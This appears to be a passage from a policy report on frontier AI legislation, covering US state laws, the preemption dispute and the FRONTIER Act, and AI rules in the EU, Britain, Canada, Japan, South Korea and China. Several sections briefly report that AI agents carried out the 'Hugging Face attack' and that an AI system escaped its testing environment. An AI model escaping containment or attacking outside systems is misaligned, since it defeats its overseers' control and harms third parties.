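| California SB 53: law, 2025 | Democratic | Anthropic in favour; OpenAI and Meta not publicly opposed | Three advocacy groups sponsored it | White House plan to limit AI funding to states with strict rules |
| New York RAISE: signed 2025, amended 2026 | Democratic | Companies wanted SB 53's terms | Parents in favour; NetChoice and AI Alliance against | Executive order eight days before signing |
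| Illinois SB 315: law, 2026 | Democratic | OpenAI and Anthropic in favour | Secure AI in favour; four trade associations against | White House asking Congress to override state laws |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405: law, 2026 | Democratic | None on the committee's list for SB 813 | Fathom sponsored SB 813; TechNet opposed it | As for Illinois |
| Utah HB 286: died, 2026 | Republican | — | — | Letter against this bill |
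| Colorado AI Act: replaced, 2026 | Democratic | xAI sued | EPIC criticised the replacement | Justice Department joined the suit |
| Michigan HB 4668: not passed | Divided | — | — | As for Illinois |
| Massachusetts S 2630: not passed | Democratic | — | — | As for Illinois |

### Do only light bills pass?

CSIS concludes that the strictest bills failed while those close to existing company practice became law. But of the six state bills it compares, only SB 1047 had clearly failed by June 2026. The evidence is stronger that strict clauses were dropped. None of the later bills compared includes SB 1047's shutdown requirement, New York dropped its ban on releasing dangerous models, and both New York and California removed mandatory audits.

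Legislators were often willing to pass heavier rules. SB 1047 passed both chambers in California, and New York's Senate approved the ban on dangerous releases almost unanimously. California's governor then vetoed SB 1047, and New York's governor rewrote the New York bill. The finding therefore seems to describe what governors would sign more accurately than what legislatures would pass. Governors may worry more than legislators about losing a large industry, or they may be easier to lobby.

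Utah and Colorado, which are outside the CSIS comparison, complicate it. Utah's bill was fairly light and still failed, so even a modest bill can fail when a president of the legislature's own party objects. Colorado passed a broad law and replaced it about two years later, so a demanding law can pass but may not last.

Despite opposition from four trade associations, Illinois enacted the audit requirement that California and New York had dropped. Its law is an exception because it requires more than its predecessors did, but less of one if judged by whether leading developers accept it. Anthropic had argued since 2024 that some form of outside testing would eventually be legally required, and in June 2026 it called for binding tests and audits. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill. On this view, the audit requirement passed when two large developers stopped resisting it and the trade associations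 could no longer claim to speak for the companies that would have to pay for the audits.

This is the best evidence among the states that a divided industry helps a binding rule pass. But the audit was cheap for a company with $500 million in revenue, and it checked the company mainly against its own promises. The developers' support is therefore weak evidence of what they would do if an auditor could declare a model too dangerous to release.

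### What nine cases can support

Illinois differed from New York in its governor, its sponsors, the position of the two developers and the timing of Mythos. Any of these could explain why Illinois kept the audit requirement, and there are too few cases to tell which ones mattered.

The cases also aren't independent. Hochul took New York's text from California's SB 53, and Illinois legislators modelled theirs on both earlier laws. The three laws are therefore closer to one success for disclosure rules, which two other states copied with changes, than to three separate successes. The same few companies lobbied in each state and could use what they learned in one when lobbying in the next.

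With so few cases, it is easier to rule out simple explanations than to confirm one. Illinois required audits without a disaster on the scale of the elixir deaths, and Utah's bill failed even though its duties were light. Democrats control all three states with laws on frontier developers, but party control may not be the deciding factor. Every Republican who voted in the Illinois House supported SB 315, and no Republican on the Utah committee voted against HB 286. Utah's Republican legislators seemed willing to regulate frontier developers until the White House told them not to.

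## Congress and the dispute over federal preemption

An executive order cannot cancel a state law. That takes a federal statute, or a court ruling that the state law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. Companies that want one set of AI rules for the whole country therefore need Congress to act, and members who want safety requirements can ask for them in return.

Suppose differing state laws cost a developer 30 a year. A moratorium on state laws would eliminate that cost. A federal safety law with full preemption would cost 20, and the same law with floor preemption would cost 35 because some stricter state rules would remain. The developer would prefer the moratorium, but if it couldn't get one, it would still save 10 a year under full preemption. It would oppose the version with floor preemption. State laws can therefore help a federal rule pass by making the status quo expensive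 for companies, but they can also block one if their defenders refuse to give them up in a deal or if companies still hope for a moratorium.

### The moratorium and the defence bill

The ten-year moratorium proposed in 2025 would have given companies preemption without imposing any safety duties on them. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, led the effort. Under his proposal, states that enforced AI rules would have lost federal funding (Butler, 2025, *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*). Republicans put the moratorium in a budget bill, which the Senate can pass by a simple majority. They held 53 seats, so they didn't need any Democratic votes.

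The preemption provision failed because Republicans abandoned it. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee forced the vote to remove it, and at least 52 Republicans were among the 99 senators who voted with her. Worker and consumer groups had argued that states would lose tools they were already using, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026) describes a later Blackburn bill that combines preemption with protections for children, intellectual property and conservative speech. The bill suggests that Republicans found these protections missing from the earlier provision.

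Senators probably agreed less than the 99 to 1 vote suggests. A senator who liked the moratorium had little to gain by voting for it once it was sure to lose, and Cruz said two months later that the idea was "not at all dead". Its supporters next tried and failed to attach it to the defence bill, which attracts unrelated provisions because Congress passes one every year.

### What Executive Order 14365 achieved

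President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. It threatened states with lawsuits and the loss of federal money, and told federal agencies to look for ways to override state rules.

The lawsuits had the clearest effect. In January 2026, the Justice Department set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. Colorado replaced its law on AI discrimination a few weeks after the department joined xAI's suit challenging the law, although xAI might have got the same result alone.

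The threat to withhold money achieved less. The order made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a $42.5 billion broadband programme, and gave the Commerce Department 90 days to identify those laws. In May, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*, that work and a related proceeding at the Federal Communications Commission were still stalled. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia, two of them Republicans, had opposed the commission's efforts. The Federal Trade Commission voted in July to seek comments on its own theory of preemption, but that request does not override any state law.

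New York, Connecticut and Illinois enacted AI laws after Trump signed the order. The order may have discouraged legislators from introducing other bills, but that effect would be hard to measure.

### The March 2026 framework

The order also called for a federal statute, and the White House sent Congress a four-page outline on 20 March 2026. The outline said that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development" or to penalise developers when someone else misuses their product (Los Angeles Times, *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation*, 2026). States would keep their general laws against fraud and harm to children, and could still decide where companies build data centres.

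In return, the framework offered protections for children, creators and households facing higher electricity bills. It opposed creating a new federal body to regulate AI. The protections were an attempt to win back Republicans like Blackburn, and the framework offered little to people worried about catastrophic risk.

House Republican leaders endorsed the framework at once. Associated Press' *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026) points out that they also needed Democrats, because an ordinary bill, unlike a budget bill, needs 60 votes in the Senate. The leaders planned to attach preemption to a package of children's online safety bills, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption of State AI*.

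Meanwhile, states kept passing laws. Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a think tank, warned in May that preemption gets harder the longer Congress waits (Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands*, 2026). Each new state law gives companies another reason to want a national standard, as state food laws did before 1906. It also gives officials and campaigners something to lose if Congress overrides it.

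### Opposition to the June draft

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which paired preemption with safety duties. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and pass an outside audit every six months. Fines could have reached $1 million a day. For three years, states could not have enforced laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, though they could still have regulated how people use them.

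The audits would have been twice as frequent as those in Illinois. Even so, the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, and the consumer group Public Citizen opposed the draft within hours. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that two trade associations, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported it.

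Many opponents doubted that courts could separate building an AI system from using it. If a state required companies to test hiring software for bias before selling it, a developer could argue that the rule regulated how it built the software, and a court might strike the rule down. On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned in a letter that the industry would use the clause this way.

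State legislators also stood to lose the power to respond to new dangers. Doug Fiefia, who sponsored Utah's failed bill and signed the letter, later called three years "a lifetime in AI". Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation complained that the draft would turn a floor for state law into a federal ceiling. His group ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose any ban on state AI laws.

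Broadband Breakfast reports that the draft's safety requirements on transparency and audits would have expired after three years, along with the freeze. States would then have regained their powers, but a company that expected the requirements to lapse would have had less reason to invest in meeting them.

Trahan's party was divided. The leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". One of them, Ted Lieu, had led a bipartisan AI task force with Obernolte. House Democrats were preparing their own AI agenda for the midterms, so a deal with a Republican could have weakened their campaign as well as state law.

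### What the FRONTIER Act would require

As a single bill, the draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees. Its authors split it up, and 11 bills carrying most of the package cleared the Science Committee in July, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The frontier safety rules became the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July.

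OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents that week. Erin Houchin, a Republican co-sponsor, cited an AI system's escape from its testing environment as a reason to pass the bill. The attack gave the sponsors a vivid example but did not inspire the bill, since most of the bill's ideas were already in the June draft.

The table lists the duties in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The dollar figures cover the previous three years, and larger developers must also meet the duties in the rows above.

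| Developer | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | A model trained with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year; register with the Commerce Department |
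| Very large | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Hire a licensed organisation to judge whether its precautions are adequate, with a report at least every six months |

The FRONTIER Act's duty on very large developers would go further than any state law. In Illinois, an auditor mainly checks whether a company keeps its own promises. Under the Act, a verification organisation would also judge whether those promises are good enough, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This would be hard to judge because there is no agreed way to estimate either the benefits or the risk.

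A failed assessment would not automatically stop a model. The developer would have 14 days to describe its planned response, and the verifier would have another 7 to say whether that was enough. The bill sets fines for refusing access or misreporting, but not for inadequate precautions. However, the Commerce Department could write rules on when a developer must correct a problem. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

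The secretary could then suspend a model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it on new findings. Companies could ask for a hearing and later go to court. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who willfully broke one could go to prison for up to 10 years.

Most other violations carry a fine of up to $1 million for each day they continue. State attorneys general could also sue under the federal law, but their cases would pause if the US Attorney General brought one over the same violation.

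Developers would also gain protection from the federal government. The emergency process would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If officials repeated June's export controls on Mythos and Fable and cited safety, a developer could challenge the controls for bypassing the act.

### What states would give up

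The bill would bar states from putting "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning outside audits, incident reporting or disclosure about catastrophic risk. States could still protect children, regulate how people and businesses use AI, and enforce laws that apply to everyone. The bar covers fewer kinds of state law than the June draft, but it has no end date.

*Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an online critique, reports that the sponsors' summary lists existing laws among those the bill would displace, despite the word "new." They include California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

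Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) explains that the clause matches preemption to the functions the act covers, but the match is imperfect. The clause protects anyone who builds an AI model, while the federal duties start at 10^26 operations. For smaller developers this would amount to a moratorium, because states could not require them to disclose catastrophic risks and no federal rule would either. This gap could widen, since the Commerce Department could raise the bill's thresholds but not lower them.

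The bill also leaves out the June draft's protections for whistleblowers. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* notes that an employee could lose their job for reporting an incident to the government. State whistleblower laws would probably remain in force, since they fall outside the three areas.

The bargain gives safety advocates a permanent federal regulator, outside assessment of the largest developers' precautions and a power to halt dangerous models. Developers get uniform rules on catastrophic risk and protection from sudden federal action. Chemical companies accepted a stronger EPA in 2016 on similar terms. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic co-sponsor, called the FRONTIER Act imperfect but said Congress needed a bill like it that could pass and be signed (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

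In September, 107 Democrats asked the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, to cancel a recess and vote on AI safeguards. One of them, Sam Liccardo of Silicon Valley, said large developers and safety advocates both supported disclosure and outside audits. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December, but by the end of November Trahan was rewriting the bill.

### The midterms and the move to a floor

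Democrats won both chambers on 3 November. They will hold 56 of 100 Senate seats and at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, with three House seats undecided when Lau and colleagues wrote. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. That gives legislators a reason to act but little guidance on how, because the poll grouped AI with data centres. A voter angry about electricity prices would count the same as one afraid of losing control of advanced models.

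On 19 November Trahan released an outline that would change the bill's preemption clause to floor preemption, so state laws more protective than the federal law would survive. Her revision would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when companies use AI systems to help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte has not agreed, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

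The election changed what she needed to offer. In July, Republicans controlled the House, so she had reason to accept full preemption. Her own party will control it from January, and many of its members disliked the original trade.

A floor would mainly protect laws that states have not written yet. The July bill already matches Illinois on annual audits and New York on the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. But Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November, so stricter state laws are plausible. That gives companies more reason to want preemption than they had in July and Democrats less reason to grant it.

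The outline leaves open who would decide whether a state law is more protective. Suppose a state required incident reports within 24 hours but audits only every two years. If courts compared the laws clause by clause, a developer would have to meet the state's reporting deadline and the federal audit schedule. If they compared each law as a whole, nobody could be sure which law applied until a judge ruled.

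### Committees, 60 votes and a veto

H.R. 9925 will lapse when the new Congress meets in January, and its supporters will have to introduce it again. The House referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee. Obernolte and Trahan both sit on Energy and Commerce, which could help if they still agree. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker, has not ruled out a special AI panel, which some incoming committee leaders oppose. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen had supported a joint committee on AI, but Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as leader over him on 1 December. Even if members agree on a bill, deciding who writes it could take months.

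Democrats would then need the votes of at least four Republican senators, which even nearly unanimous support in the House doesn't guarantee. In September the House voted 417 to 3 for a bill to make data centres pay for the grid upgrades they need, but Senate Democrats later blocked it even though 57 senators sided against them (Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory*, 2026). In the next Senate, Republicans could use the same 60-vote rule to block a safety bill.

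President Trump could also veto the bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so if every member voted, Democrats would need as many as 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Trump asked Congress for preemption in March, so full preemption gives him a reason to sign a safety law he might otherwise reject. He would have much less reason to sign one that only set a floor.

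Congress could compromise by setting a cut-off date, as the 2016 chemicals law did to preserve older state restrictions. That would keep the laws of California, New York and Illinois in force, but it would not protect future state laws, which a federal floor is mainly meant to protect.

### What would show the bargain succeeding or failing

Keith reports that at a panel on 1 December, neither Fiefia nor Alan Butler, who leads the privacy group EPIC, expected a comprehensive federal AI law within a year. Matt Schruers, head of the trade group CCIA, expected some federal action but questioned how comprehensive it would be. He also said the industry's objective was a harmonised national approach, not preemption "for its own sake".

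The text and sponsors of Trahan's revision will be the earliest evidence of whether a deal can still be reached. If Obernolte or another influential Republican co-sponsors a version with binding duties, the bargain is still possible. A bill with only Democratic sponsors could pass the House and then stall indefinitely in the Senate. Support from four Republican senators would matter more than another large House vote.

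Court rulings could change what companies must accept in exchange for federal preemption. If judges accept the administration's argument that existing federal law already overrides state AI rules, companies could get preemption without accepting any new duties. If judges clearly reject it, companies would have to go back to Congress. The exchange of preemption for new duties would also fail if Congress attached preemption to a defence or child safety bill and left out the duties on frontier developers.

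State legislatures will meet in early 2027, before Congress is likely to finish anything, and Fiefia plans to try again in Utah. If Utah and the states that Democrats have just won copy the laws of California, New York and Illinois, companies may already have most of the uniformity they want and less reason to accept a strict federal law. If those states instead pass conflicting or much stricter rules, companies will want full preemption more, and Trahan could ask for more in exchange.

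## The European Union and other jurisdictions

While Congress was still debating whether to regulate frontier developers, the European Union began enforcing duties it had agreed in December 2023. Those duties nearly became voluntary three weeks before the deal, when the EU's three largest governments proposed leaving the most general models to industry codes. Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and China reached different results with the same technology in the same years.

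### How general-purpose models entered the AI Act

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The bill sorted AI systems by use. It banned a few uses, set strict requirements for "high-risk" ones such as screening job applicants, and left most others unregulated. General-purpose models didn't fit this scheme, because the same model could write poems or rank job applicants, and its developer might not know how it would be used.

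The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, raised the problem in a public consultation in August 2021. That November Slovenia, then chairing the Council (the body where national governments vote on EU laws), suggested that such models might need separate treatment. ChatGPT appeared a year later. Its popularity surprised EU legislators, according to *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024). Institute staff argue in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* (Tech Policy Press) that ChatGPT only made a known gap "politically impossible to ignore". They have a reason to stress their own foresight, but Slovenia's earlier suggestion supports their claim that the gap was already known.

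ChatGPT's release, though not a focusing event in the usual sense, showed legislators that millions of people would soon use a kind of AI that their bill barely covered. In June 2023 the European Parliament adopted a position that would have legally required developers of "foundation models", the term then in use, to assess and reduce risks before release and document how their models worked.

Parliament and the Council then had to agree on one text, with the Commission helping to broker it. That autumn the Commission informally suggested two tiers of rules for foundation models, according to Open Future's *AI Act and Open Source*. All developers of these models would follow basic practices such as documentation and testing, and the most significant models would also undergo evaluations or outside audits.

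### Three governments ask for codes instead

In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper opposing statutory rules for foundation models. They preferred "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" to untested legal norms, according to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023). The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation* reported that a code would have bound the companies that signed it, with no sanctions at first. A company that refused to sign would have had little obligation under the code.

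Two European developers, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, had pressed for lighter rules. As in Kennard's model, both had reason to worry if OpenAI or Google could comply more cheaply. National governments then backed the firms, which had little political influence of their own at EU level. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) recounts that President Emmanuel Macron openly lobbied for exemptions for open-source developers such as Mistral.

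Parliament wanted the duties in the law itself. On 28 November a group of AI experts warned the German government in a letter that dropping foundation models from the Act would be a historic failure. Critics of the joint paper objected that nobody outside a company would check whether it followed a code, and that it would face no consequences if it didn't. European businesses that built products on other companies' models also stood to lose from the paper, because a law could require developers to tell them what a model could and couldn't do.

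France, Germany and Italy were one government short of being able to block the Act. The Council can normally pass a law if 55% of governments, representing 65% of the EU's population, vote for it. The three countries together have about 47% of the population, enough to keep a law below 65%, but a blocking minority must include at least four governments. Even so, the country chairing the Council would have been reluctant to outvote the EU's three largest members, which gave them more influence than their votes alone.

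According to Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise*, Spain, which then held the Council presidency, put a compromise to the national ambassadors on 1 December, five days before the final talks, but the three governments still did not support it. France was the firmest opponent, while other governments were somewhat more flexible, Table.Media reported before the talks.

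### The December compromise

Negotiators reached a provisional agreement on 9 December after three days of talks. The table compares it with what the three governments had asked for.

| | Joint paper, November 2023 | AI Act as agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the duties | A code of conduct | The Act |
| Who must comply | Companies that sign | Every developer that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market |
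| Penalty | None at first | Fines, after a delay |
| Role of a code | Replaces legal duties | Offers one way to meet them |
| Most demanding duties | None in law | Only for models that pose "systemic risk" |

The compromise gave Parliament binding duties while limiting the top tier to a few models, as the reluctant governments wanted. The tier was narrow largely because of its compute threshold of 10^25 operations. When negotiators agreed on that figure, the Commission thought it would cover OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini, so Mistral would face only the lighter duties unless it trained a much larger model. Open models were also exempt from some of the documentation duties unless they posed systemic risk.

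France and its allies had another chance to stop the Act when national ambassadors considered the final text early in 2024. They weighed the drawbacks of reopening the negotiations and approved it, according to the International Bar Association's *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act*. Parliament approved the Act on 13 March.

### Why it helped to have a bill already

By the time France, Germany and Italy objected, Parliament had voted for duties on foundation models and the Council had spent two years on the rest of the Act. It was too late for the three governments to stop the duties in committee. They had to persuade Parliament to drop them or accept blame for the collapse of a law that most governments wanted. Parliament and the governments could also trade concessions on other parts of the Act. Governments wanted exceptions for police use of facial recognition, for example,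 and Parliament wanted tight limits on it.

A separate bill on general-purpose models would have started from a much weaker position. Only the Commission can propose an EU law, so opponents could have concentrated on persuading it not to. Even if it had proposed one in 2024, a newly elected Parliament would have considered the bill just as governments were turning from safety to investment. CSIS dates that change partly by the names of the international AI summits, which went from "Safety" in 2023 to "Action" in 2025. By November 2025 the Commission was proposing to delay parts of the AI Act.

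This is a counterfactual, so the record cannot confirm it. Most of the companies that would have to meet the strictest duties were also American, which made those duties easier for European politicians to support. Binding AI rules already had broad support in Europe before ChatGPT, including among the businesses in the 2020 consultation that Tallberg and colleagues studied. The existing bill probably mattered because it let supporters use a brief period of attention, much as the stalled American drug bill did in 1938.

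### A voluntary code with a law behind it

Article 56 of the Act provides for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, as Farrell and Emborg explain in *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. Independent experts wrote the code in consultation with companies, campaigners and others, and the Commission published it in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to developers of models with systemic risk.

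The code's signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Mistral, whose interests had helped to justify self-regulation in 2023, joined a code backed by fines. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

Meta refused to sign the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Meta still has all of the Act's duties on its general-purpose models, whereas under the 2023 joint paper its refusal would have left it with no European duties on them.

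A company gains much less by staying out of the European code than by free-riding on an ordinary pledge, because the law still applies to the company, which also loses an agreed way to prove compliance. That may be why most of the relevant developers joined, though some may simply have wanted good relations with their regulator.

### The first months of enforcement

Developers of general-purpose models had to comply with the duties from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply, according to EUbusiness.

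The European Commission's AI Office can now demand information, test a model, order a developer to reduce risks, fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, or have the model withdrawn. A company with €20 billion in revenue could be fined up to €600 million, compared with California's maximum of $1 million. But *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, from the European Commission, describes dialogue as the office's "first tool of choice".

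The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. According to Mondaq, one set of requests asked leading developers about security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models after release. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the office.

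The office then had to deal with the summer's incidents, including the Hugging Face attack, but it was unclear whether the Act covered them. The Act generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and several legal experts thought this exemption applied. A Commission official replied that the Act applies if a model escapes its test environment and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. If a court disagreed, one of the world's strongest AI laws would not cover the best-known AI incident of 2026. The FRONTIER Act avoids some of this problem by letting the US commerce secretary suspend a model's development or internal use.

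On 6 November the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions, asking how many incidents there had been, which had affected Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the companies had filed incident reports, as the Act requires. But her officials had learned of some incidents from the press, ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing, which limits what any reporting duty can achieve.

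As of mid-October the Commission had found no breach and imposed no penalty, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. In an open letter that Uuk (2026) summarises in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the campaign groups The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain asked EU leaders to use every power in the Act, up to fines and removal from the market. They also complained that the most demanding duties rely on what developers say about themselves.

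Some European companies wanted firmer action too. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology firms, said Europe's response to the July attack had been "silence", according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. The alliance's members mostly buy or compete with the large American models, so they may benefit when a regulator restrains their suppliers and rivals.

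Staff numbers could limit enforcement. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reports that the EU announced a new team of 38 people in July 2026. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a Pour Demain report recommending at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Fining an American developer would also add to an existing political dispute with the United States, so even when the rules are binding, the officials who later enforce them have to decide whether a fine is worth the conflict.

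### What the Omnibus delayed

The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, postponed the Act's rules on high-risk AI systems, which were due to apply from August 2026. Most will now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for systems built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. From 2 December 2026, the Omnibus also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

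The Omnibus delayed the high-risk rules but left the enforcement date for general-purpose models unchanged. The comparison is useful because both sets of duties came from the same Act and the same institutions. The official reason for the delay was that the technical standards companies would use to comply with the high-risk rules were not ready. The politics also differed, since high-risk rules affect banks, employers and manufacturers in every EU country, while the strictest duties on general-purpose models affect a few companies, most of them foreign. The businesses facing the high-risk rules had national governments and employers' associations to speak for them, and they got the delay, although Olson's reasoning implies that the developers should have.

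France's public position also seems to have softened. At a meeting on 1 December 2026 where other ministers called for a global agreement, French digital minister Anne Le Hénanff said that Europe should play an important part in shaping AI safety frameworks, according to UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*. Supporting an agreement that does not yet exist is easier than supporting a fine, so her statement is weak evidence of whether France would back tough enforcement.

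### Britain had the votes but no bill

The Labour Party won 411 of the 650 seats in the House of Commons in July 2024. Its manifesto had promised binding regulation for the few companies that develop the most powerful AI models, and the King's Speech that month repeated the aim more cautiously. By convention, the House of Lords does not block a bill that carries out a manifesto promise. Few governments have been in a better position to pass a frontier AI law, but the Labour government had not introduced a bill to do so by September 2026.

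Britain's main safety body, the AI Security Institute, tests frontier models before and after release, but developers give it access voluntarily. Some of these developers also made promises at the Seoul summit, which Britain co-hosted.

In February 2025 *The Guardian* reported that ministers had delayed the bill partly to avoid clashing with the Trump administration. A few months later it reported that they now planned a broader bill that would also cover copyright, a subject of bitter dispute between musicians, publishers and AI companies. Adding copyright gave the bill many more opponents. By the end of 2025 more than 100 parliamentarians had backed a campaign for binding rules on the most powerful systems, but backbenchers cannot force a British government to find time for a bill.

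So Britain had a governing party on record in favour of a law, and opponents had almost no stage at which they could block a bill. But there was no draft, and ministers stopped treating the subject as urgent. It is hard to say how strongly developers opposed a law, because the government never published a text for them to oppose.

### Canada had a bill and ran out of time

Canada introduced its Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT, as part of a larger privacy bill, C-27. It would have put duties on "high-impact" systems, with fines of up to C$25 million or 5% of worldwide revenue for the worst offences. In late 2023 the responsible minister proposed amendments to cover general-purpose systems. Up to that point, Canada's path looks much like Europe's.

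The bill was still in committee in January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and Parliament was prorogued, which ended the session and killed all unfinished government bills. Trudeau led a minority government, so he needed another party's support to pass the bill.

Supporters of regulation also disagreed about this bill. Yoshua Bengio, the Montreal AI researcher, urged members of Parliament to pass it quickly. Civil-society groups complained that the government had written it without proper consultation and left too much to later regulations. Several wanted the AI part taken out and rewritten, and this division among likely supporters made the bill easier to block. Large technology companies asked for narrower definitions.

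Canada's next government emphasized using AI more than regulating it, and no replacement with binding duties on frontier developers appears to have become law by late 2026. Canada launched a voluntary code for advanced generative AI in 2023 that was supposed to precede the bill, and the code remains in place after the bill failed. Canada has also proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI, according to Uuk.

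The Canadian case weakens the argument that Europe passed an AI law mainly because a bill was already under way. A draft helps only if someone with power is determined to finish it before the session ends. In the EU, the June 2024 election gave negotiators a deadline, and if they had missed it, the next Parliament could have continued work on the bill.

### Japan and South Korea chose different amounts of compulsion

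Japan's AI promotion law passed in May 2025 and took full effect that September. It sets up a national AI strategy, lets the government investigate harmful uses and give companies guidance, and asks businesses to cooperate. It contains no penalties. In early 2024, a team in the governing Liberal Democratic Party had outlined a stricter law that would have designated developers of the most advanced models, required them to test for risks and punished those that didn't comply.

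The government instead chose to rely on existing laws and voluntary guidelines, an approach that Japanese business groups favoured. Ministers also wanted to increase AI use, which was lower in Japan than in many other rich countries. The team's outline had proposed binding rules, but no organised group was willing to fight for them, and no scandal or accident created an opportunity to do so.

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act almost unanimously on 26 December 2024, and the law took effect on 22 January 2026. The act combined 19 bills. It supports the industry with measures such as data centres and training, requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with generative AI, and sets duties for "high-impact" uses. Developers of models above a compute threshold, which the government set at 10^26 operations, must identify and reduce risks throughout a model's life.

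The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. A company that breaches the safety duty can be fined only if it then disobeys an official order to correct the problem. Probably no Korean model was above the threshold when the law took effect, so domestic developers had little reason to resist the safety duty. Start-ups still complained that the rules were unclear. Civil-society groups objected that the act banned no uses of AI and gave little protection to people harmed by AI.

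The Korean law passed just over three weeks after President Yoon Suk Yeol's failed attempt to impose martial law, and 12 days after the Assembly impeached him. A political crisis ended Canada's bill at almost the same time, but Korea's law survived because both main parties already agreed on the text and the same package included support for industry. Reaching that agreement meant accepting weak penalties. The law's obligations are binding, but a $20,000 fine is not much of a threat to a company that trains frontier models.

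### China regulates by agency order

China had binding rules on generative AI before the EU finished its Act. The Cyberspace Administration, which regulates the internet, and six other bodies issued measures that took effect in August 2023. Companies whose services are offered to the public and could influence opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the state. Companies have also had to label AI-generated content since September 2025.

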